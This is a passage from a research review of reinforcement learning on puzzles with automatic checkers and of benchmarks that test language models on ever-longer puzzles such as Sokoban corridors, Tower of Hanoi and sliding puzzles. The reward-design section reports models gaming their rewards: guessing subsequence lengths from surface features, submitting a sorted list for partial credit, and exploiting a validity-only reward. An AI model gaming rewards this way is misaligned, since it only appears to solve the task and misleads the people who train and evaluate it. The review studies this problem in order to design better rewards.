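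The reward may explain this. A model that always gives a safe, valid tour with a quality of 0.3 gets 1.3 each time. If it searches for the best tour instead, it gets 2 when it succeeds and −0.5 when the tour is invalid, so searching gives a higher average reward only if it succeeds more than 72% of the time. NPG-Muse's reward gives 2 for an optimal solution, at most 0.5 for any other valid one and −1 for an invalid one, plus the same format bonus in each case. With that reward, the break-even success rate is about 35%.

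Even so, a graded reward did better than the alternatives in the experiments of Li and colleagues. It gave 93.1% valid answers and an average quality of 46.6%, compared with 86.6% and 17.8% for a binary reward, and 76.2% and 25.6% for a coarser reward that did not use the heuristic. The paper's headline improvement of 28.8% is the difference in quality between the graded and binary rewards, in percentage points. The advantage nearly vanished when they trained on the TSP alone. The model without the heuristic's score produced valid tours 90.0% of the time, with an average quality of 25.6%, and the best version with the score reached 100% and 29.0%. Among valid tours, the average quality was 28% without the score and 29% with it.

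Wang and colleagues found a smaller difference between graded and binary rewards on three graph problems: the TSP, the largest set of linked points, and graph edit distance (the fewest changes that turn one network into another). The graded reward raised the share of optimal answers from 49.2% to 51.1% and cut the average response from 11,910 tokens to 7,931. Some of the reduction in length probably comes from a separate penalty for repeated text, which the binary version lacked. The model had already learned to solve many of the training problems by imitation, so it often earned the binary reward, which made that reward less of a handicap here.

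A model can game either kind of reward. It can game a right-or-wrong reward when the answer is a single number that it can guess. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that subsequence is 335, 452, 606, so its length is 3. When they rewarded only the length, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. Simple features of the list, such as how often the values rise, then predicted most of the variation in its answers, but none of the variation in the untrained model's answers. The trained model had apparently learned to estimate the length without finding the subsequence. When they rewarded the exact subsequence, the share of lists on which the model's most common answer was entirely right rose from about 8% to 42%.

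Partial credit has a weakness too, as Alam and Rastogi found when they rewarded one step of a method. Their other task was to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible, and the standard method starts by sorting them by finishing time. Rewarding correct sorting led the model to submit the sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy fell to nearly 0%. The model recovered when they switched to rewarding the right answer after 10 updates, but not when they switched after 30.

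A reward for validity alone is the easiest to exploit, since the answers in the last column of the first table would all receive the full reward. Li and colleagues report that models trained with this reward exploited it early in training.

### Matching the difficulty to the model

Like the puzzle agents that never earned a reward, the model learns nothing when every answer in a group scores the same. This happens when a problem is so easy that the model always solves it or so hard that it never does. To avoid this, *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) raises the difficulty as the model improves. It uses 400 problem generators with verifiers, covering tasks such as sorting, Sudoku, integration and finding paths in networks. Each generator has a difficulty level, starting at 0, that sets, for example, the length of the list to sort.

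For each generator, the training program works as follows:

1. It keeps a lowest and a highest level, both 0 at the start, and draws each new problem from a random level between them.
2. It counts the model's attempts and correct answers at the highest level only.
3. Once there are enough attempts, it checks whether at least 90% were correct. If so, it raises the highest level by one.
4. It resets the counts.
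5. If the range has become wider than a set limit, it raises the lowest level too. With a limit of four levels, a model that has just reached level 9 gets problems from levels 6 to 9.

The model therefore trains on problems near the limit of its ability. The range of difficulty never moves down, and the model must be able to solve at least some problems at level 0. Zeng and colleagues also require that anyone who can solve a harder problem can solve an easier one of the same kind. For example, a model that can sort eleven numbers can sort ten by adding a smaller number at the front. This guarantees that the hardest problems at each level are at least as hard as the hardest at the level below, but a typical problem could still be easier, as with the n-queens puzzle.

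They compared this method with three fixed ranges, levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100, by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on sorting and on multiplication. They tracked the share of problems on which the model's attempts earned different rewards, because it learns only from those. With levels 0 to 1, this share fell to zero once the model had mastered both levels, and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, it stayed well below the adaptive method's share because most problems were too hard. The range from 0 to 20 had an unfair advantage because the test used the same levels, but the adaptive method matched or beat it.

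A designer could tune a fixed difficulty range by hand for one task, but doing so for hundreds would be impractical. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 generators at once, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 depending on the generator. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covers all these levels, yet it gave worse results than the adaptive method for all four models. The same level evidently represents a different difficulty in each generator, so each one needs its own range.

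Simpler schedules help too. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) taught a model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever its success rate passed 70%. It learned faster than a model trained on all lengths from the start, and finished with a higher score even on the longest words. Li and colleagues went from easy to hard problems on a fixed timetable. Repeating this cycle three times gave 93.0% valid answers, compared with 72.6% after a single pass.

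### Gains on other tasks

Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 generators in areas such as algebra, logic, graphs and games. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on some tasks in one area and tested it on another task from the same area. The score rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% in algorithmic tasks and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. The gains were smaller in cognition (40.3% to 42.3%) and games (0% to 3.3%). Each test had only 50 problems, so the gain in cognition amounts to one problem.

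Transfer between areas was often larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, and training on logic raised the score on graph problems by 9.1 points. But training on algebra lowered the score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles, by 2.3 points, and training on logic slightly lowered the score on games.

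Other teams tested their models on established benchmarks. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven puzzles, including Sudoku and nonograms, and tested it on mathematics. They do not name the model. The table compares their result with three others. MATH is a set of competition problems. The five benchmarks for NP-Engine cover logic, mathematics, science and instruction following, and the seven for NPG-Muse cover mathematics, logic and code.

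| Training problems | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, mathematics | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Reasoning Gym, mathematics | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | MATH | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| NP-Engine, ten tasks | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Five benchmarks | 50.4% | 53.6% |
| NPG-Muse, three graph problems | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Seven benchmarks | 65.6% | 68.0% |
| NPG-Muse, three graph problems | Qwen3 base, 8 billion | Seven benchmarks | 63.2% | 74.1% |
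| LogicPuzzleRL, seven puzzles | Not named | Seven mathematics benchmarks | 44.5% | 48.2% |

Zeng and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on a large collection of ordinary training problems. Training it on problems from all 400 generators for about 1,100 GPU hours raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing to train it on the original problems instead, for 3,600 GPU hours, raised the average by 0.49 points.

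Several of these teams credit their gains to the variety of tasks. The evidence from NP-Engine is weak. Training on three, five, seven and all ten tasks gave averages of 53.0%, 52.9%, 53.1% and 53.6%, compared with 50.4% before training. The best version trained on the TSP alone reached 52.9%, so one task accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points gained. Zeng and colleagues have stronger evidence because they tested a much wider range, training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 generators. Each increase improved the results on 50 unseen generators for all four starting models. Wong and colleagues also found that training on all seven puzzles together beat training on any single one. The best single puzzle, nonograms, gave 46.8%, and zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, lowered the average slightly.

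### Better reasoning, answer format or extra training

Most of the average gain in LogicPuzzleRL comes from one of its seven benchmarks, Gaokao 2024, a set of Chinese university entrance questions. The score there rose from 33.0% to 47.3% (from 30 to 43 correct answers out of 91). The other large gains are two more problems out of 30 on one contest and three more out of 40 on another. On the remaining four benchmarks, three of which got worse, the average fell by 0.7 points.

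Some of the gain may come from learning to lay out answers as the scoring program expects. Stojanovski and colleagues gave a small reward for this, and their models learned it almost at once. It may explain why their games-trained model gained 21.8 points in algebra despite learning little about games. Li and colleagues saw the biggest improvement, 6.1 points, on a test of following instructions, where the same model gained 7.0 points from training on mathematics problems alone. Neither result is surprising if RLVR of any kind teaches a model to follow the format in the prompt.

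Format can't be the whole explanation, though. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, each with its own checking program. The model was also tested on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that it already answered in the right format before this training. Reinforcement learning still raised its score from 83% to 88%, while training on worked examples left it at 82%. This is transfer from one kind of mathematics to another, a smaller step than from puzzles to mathematics.

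Comparing puzzles with other training problems shows how much of a gain is specific to puzzles. Li and colleagues' model averaged 53.6% on the five benchmarks after training on NP-hard problems, 53.9% after training on 17,000 mathematics problems instead, and 54.2% after training on both. The similar gains suggest that most of the effect comes from RLVR in general, though puzzles would still be useful if they were easier to produce. Zeng and colleagues' comparison with continued training suggests a gain specific to puzzles, because more of the old problems hardly helped. However, that model had stopped improving on those problems, so anything new had an advantage. In a fairer test, they started from a model without any such training, and 400 generators beat a collection of 103,000 mathematics problems by about 2 points.

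According to earlier work that Alam and Rastogi cite, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise the scores of some models. The gain on MATH also varied by model, with the same training problems adding 9.7 points for Qwen2.5 and 1.1 for Llama 3.2. A control run with random rewards would show how much of Qwen2.5's gain depends on rewarding correct solutions to the puzzles.

Most of the gain in NPG-Muse came from imitation. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained their models on 9,000 correct solutions written by QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average across 15 tests from 39.6% to 55.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.5%. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, the model's score rose from 11.5% to 30.6% after imitation, then fell to 23.6% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning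 mainly shortened the answers and restored accuracy that the model had lost on easy problems during imitation. Wang and colleagues attribute the 8-billion-parameter model's larger gains to its greater strength, but it was also a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had more room to improve.

Imitation had the opposite effect in Li and colleagues' study, lowering the average on the five benchmarks from 50.4% to 38.4%. Their examples included solutions only half as good as the heuristic's, while Wang and colleagues kept only optimal ones. The two studies differ in too many other ways to say whether this caused the different results.

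The best evidence for transfer from puzzles to mathematics comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They argue that earlier results, including LogicPuzzleRL's, don't show whether a model can solve new problems or has only become more reliable on those it could already sometimes solve. To test this, they gave a 7-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard olympiad problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They trained the model on four of Tatham's puzzles and no mathematics. Because it could solve almost none of the puzzles at first, they started by training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

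| Training stage | Olympiad problems solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16% |
| After imitation | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 36% |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model carried out longer chains of calculating and checking, but it proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and backtracked from failed approaches 80% less often. The novelty bonus, which rewards correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning, largely restored both habits. The scores with 32 attempts may overstate the gain, because more varied answers are more likely to include a lucky one. With or without the bonus, the trained model also solved larger puzzles than those it trained on.

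Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, show that a skill can fail to carry over to harder versions of the same task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function on strings of digits, together with an output, and asked for several inputs that produce it. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, both 31 and 86 give 31. After training, the model solved about 90% of new problems of the same kind, mostly by working backwards through the function. On three of the four harder versions, it worked backwards less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole strings until it ran out of space. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions that change the length of the string.

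Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with functions that have only one possible input for each output. These problems are not harder and look less like the test, but guessing is less likely to succeed. After this change, the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder versions. It also averaged 39.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.9% after the original training and 35.1% for the untrained model. Most of that improvement comes from nine more correct answers on three small contests with 100 problems in total. A similar change helped in Sokoban, where the model got worse during ordinary training but improved when half the levels were slightly smaller and counted as solved only if it finished within two moves of the minimum.

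The largest model in these experiments, a version of Qwen2.5, has 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of 2026. After Li and colleagues trained it on their ten tasks, its average score on the five outside benchmarks rose from 59.8% to 63.1%, about the same gain as for the 7-billion-parameter version. This is some evidence that transfer doesn't fade as models grow, at least over one doubling. Doubling the size helped more than the puzzles did, since the larger model without puzzle training scored 6.2 points higher than the smaller one with it.

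## Testing language models on longer puzzles

Researchers test how long a plan a language model can carry out by keeping a puzzle's rules fixed, lengthening its shortest solution and recording where accuracy falls. They use models as released, without extra training on the puzzle, and usually ask for the whole solution at once. A model that solves the short versions evidently understands the rules, so its failures on the long ones must have another cause. That cause may be the longer plan, but longer puzzles also give the model more to read, write and keep track of, and most of the disagreement is about which of these lowers accuracy.

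### One box in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the straight Sokoban corridors mentioned in the section on planning, in which the keeper pushes a single box to the far end by repeating one move. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of 5, and each length appeared in four orientations, giving 80 maps. The prompt contained the rules, the meaning of each symbol and one solved example. Each model tried every map eight times, with at most 32,768 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the shortest solution exactly.

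Monti and colleagues listed the models as DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-5, but labelled the GPT-5 results GPT-5-mini, which is a smaller model. All three did well on short corridors, got rapidly worse over the middle lengths and almost always failed on the longest. Accuracy fell consistently once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. GPT-5-mini also had an odd peak in accuracy at length 50, which Monti and colleagues tentatively attributed to memorisation.

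The token limit doesn't explain the fall. Correct answers used only about 30 to 50 more tokens for each extra square, so a corridor of 100 squares should have needed a few thousand. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same move or piece of reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability q, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one, it gets all n steps of a solution right with probability qⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds on 25 steps 78% of the time and on 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 98% and 90% of the time. The success rate therefore falls with length even if the model is equally good at every step, and cutting the error rate per step tenfold allows solutions about ten times as long at the same success rate.

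Monti and colleagues explain their results with this formula, where the error is a small chance of miscounting at each square. The formula explains why accuracy falls, but not why it falls so abruptly. A model that solved 95% of 20-step corridors would have an error rate of about 0.26% per step, so the formula would predict 86% accuracy at 60 steps and 77% at 100. For accuracy to collapse, errors must become more frequent as the corridor gets longer, which could happen if long rows of identical symbols are harder to count than short ones.

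### Poor planning or poor counting

Once the model knows which way to push, it can only get the number of moves wrong. Monti and colleagues also think that counting is the main problem. In an ordinary game, counting too many moves wouldn't matter, because extra pushes against the end wall have no effect. An answer of 200 pushes in the right direction would solve every corridor in the test, but it would score zero under exact matching.

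The second experiment supports the counting explanation. The model only had to describe the level in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and a conventional planning program then found the moves. GPT-5-mini was the only model tested that used the tools reliably, and it had four attempts per map instead of eight.

The planner improved accuracy only modestly. GPT-5-mini wrote a description with a syntax error in just 7 of the 320 attempts. In most of the other failures, the planner correctly solved a corridor of the wrong length. The model also did worse on vertical corridors, where every square is on its own line of text. A planner can't correct a misread map, so the 25-move figure reflects reading and counting more than planning. Monti and colleagues say the corridors give only a lower bound on planning ability.

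### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi

A similar argument had begun in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on four puzzles. They concluded that these models had not developed generalisable reasoning.

One of the puzzles was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks means moving the top n − 1 out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another puzzle was river crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

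Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) nearly every time, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. On river crossing, most failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The models' reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter near the sizes where accuracy collapsed. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

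Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment, partly because long solutions don't fit in the answer. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move and adds the chance of a perfect answer for a model that gets 99.9% of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the move list | Chance of a perfect answer at 99.9% per move |
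|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

Listing the moves for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with thirteen disks would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. Accuracy collapsed with far fewer disks, but Lawsen argued that models cut long answers short before they have to, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". The second objection was that a river crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three has no solution, so models had been given a score of zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

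Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Most of the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, but there were too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and river crossing with six pairs or more. They pointed out that the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten, too early for an output limit to explain. They also tested whether the randomness in how a model picks its words caused the errors. DeepSeek R1's accuracy collapsed at eight disks with the randomness switched off, but with it on the model still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

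Later experiments also suggest that the output limit was not the main cause of the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi, and no answer reached the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

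Apple's researchers were therefore right that output limits don't explain the collapse at eight disks, but this doesn't show that the model failed to plan. Tower of Hanoi can be solved without planning ahead by following a simple rule. Every other move takes the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves that disk where it is. A model that goes wrong at move 40 has probably lost track of where the disks are. Its error rate also seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, as in the corridors. If a model averaged one error in 40 moves, it would finish the 31-move puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always finished it.

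In river crossing, a puzzle with a long solution can be easy. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so every actor always stays with their own agent. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings this way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved that case reliably. Its worst results came with five pairs and a boat for three, which has very few valid solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Shojaee and colleagues used for the three-pair puzzle. Their revised claim about river crossing rested largely on that puzzle, so it applied to the models they tested but not to reasoning models in general.

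### Tests across many kinds of puzzle

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same fall across many problems at once in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*. They built generators for 25 NP-complete problems and ran experiments on 12, including the TSP and bin packing. In their version of the TSP, the model has to give a tour no longer than a target length. Every instance has a solution, and a program checks the answer. They tested ten models without tools at ten levels of difficulty, with 90 instances per problem at each level.

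Nearly every model's success rate fell to about 10% or lower by the top level. The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the shortest common superstring problem, where the task is to find a short text that contains every string on a list. It still solved more than half of the instances at level 10, where prompts were over 50,000 tokens long. On 3-SAT, DeepSeek R1 declined the most slowly, from above 80% to 15% or less. As in Apple's study, the stronger models used more tokens as the problems got harder, up to a point, and then used fewer.

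The 10% figure is less informative than it looks, because Yang and colleagues adjusted the scale to match models' results, so that level 1 means more than 90% success and level 10 less than 10%. They say this didn't affect how they generated the instances, but the scale was meant to end where models fail, so the results can show which models do better but not that there is a fixed limit. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

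In its written reasoning on some failed instances, DeepSeek R1 gave an "educated guess" because it had already spent a long time. On a vertex-cover problem, it kept returning to the solution of the example in the prompt, which was for a different network. The problem's network had 40 points, a size that ordinary solver software handles almost instantly.

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzle families, again without tools (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, 2026). All except Claude 3.7 Sonnet were newer than the models Yang and colleagues tested. The families included Tower of Hanoi, river crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, each with five or six levels. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while Kimi K2 Thinking produced no complete, readable answer in nearly half. The average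 pass rate fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4.

The level at which performance collapsed depended on both the model and the puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved logical formulas up to level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 of Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve level 6 of Rubik's Cube, although it failed early on several other puzzles.

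A sudden drop in accuracy on longer puzzles can come from small, steady errors. In the Tower of Hanoi table, the success rate of a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time falls from 77% with eight disks to 2% with twelve, because each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. This is why the test used by Utsho and colleagues doesn't work. They reasoned in advance that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse abruptly.

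Their Sudoku results also look suspicious. Nearly all the models failed at every level, and only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking succeeded at level 1. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, the ordinary GPT-5 solved all five normal Sudoku puzzles and four of the five hard ones. The two tests used different puzzles and prompts, but Utsho and colleagues wrote each grid as a single line of 81 characters, which may have caused some of the failures.

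In that study, GPT-5 also solved all five normal puzzles and no hard ones in each of Tents, Light Up, Keen and Dominosa. On Dominosa it used about 40,000 tokens per normal puzzle and only 22,000 per hard one, but on Keen its use rose from about 14,000 to 40,000. Shorter reasoning is therefore not a reliable sign that a puzzle is beyond a model. With five puzzles per level, these figures show only roughly how far GPT-5's success rate fell.

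### What tools change

Lawsen's program for 15 disks lets a model write a few lines instead of 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues object that the method is so well known that models have probably seen the code in training, so producing it reveals little about reasoning. They also argue that a model that can't follow steps reliably is unlikely to write complicated code well. The first objection is a good one for Tower of Hanoi, but it also applies to their own test, because a model that has seen the method doesn't need to plan to list the moves either. The second is weaker, because the model has to state the rule correctly only once, and the program can then apply it thousands of times without error. A person who wrote such a program would normally get credit for understanding the puzzle.

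Lawsen's results therefore show that the models knew the rule, and Apple's show that they couldn't apply it reliably without code. Allowing code makes sense if the goal is to solve the puzzle, but not if it is to measure how long a model can keep track of a changing position.

Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems partly so that running code would not make their benchmark trivial. But problems small enough to fit in a prompt are often easy to solve with code, as with the 20-city tours in the first section. Some of the models they tested wrote code in their answers but could not run it.

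*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, in which a program can check every intermediate position. Each model answered directly in one mode and worked over repeated turns, with feedback, in the other. The second mode added up to 30 percentage points for models without extended reasoning, but only 4.8 for strong reasoning models, probably because those already do much of their own checking. GPT-5.2 had the best score, 56.0%, with repeated turns and its highest reasoning setting. For 49% of the puzzles, no model found a solution in either mode.

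### The models of late 2026

The 25-move figure is no longer a general limit. In October 2026, *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* tested seven models on 320 sliding puzzles whose shortest solutions took 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Each model had three attempts per puzzle and had to write a complete plan without tools or feedback. The table shows the five best models.

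| Model | Plans carried out without error | Average moves beyond the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 30.5 |

The three strongest models also had perfect scores on the study's separate measure of coordination, while Sol and Sonnet 5.5 scored about 85%. Astra's 960 plans averaged about 33 moves, so it made roughly 32,000 moves without a failure. If its errors were independent, its error rate would probably be below one in 10,000 moves, compared with one in 100 in the earlier example. At that rate it would complete a 100-move plan about 99% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because errors in the older tests became more frequent as the puzzles grew.

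These results also make the broader claims from 2025 that models collapse at a particular length look dated, because the strongest models of 2026 produce valid plans well past the length at which SokoBench's models began to fail. But sliding puzzles have no long corridors, so the results don't show whether the newer models can count a row of 100 identical squares. And 40 moves is still far fewer than the 255 needed for an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi.

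The remaining weakness is plan quality. The prompt asked for the shortest plan, which averaged 25 moves, but Astra's plans were about a third longer than necessary and Opus 5.5's about half longer. A valid plan can include detours and undone moves, while finding the shortest requires a model to compare alternatives. A test that scores only validity would give all three models a perfect score, and making its puzzles longer might expose bookkeeping errors before it showed anything about how well the models choose between plans.
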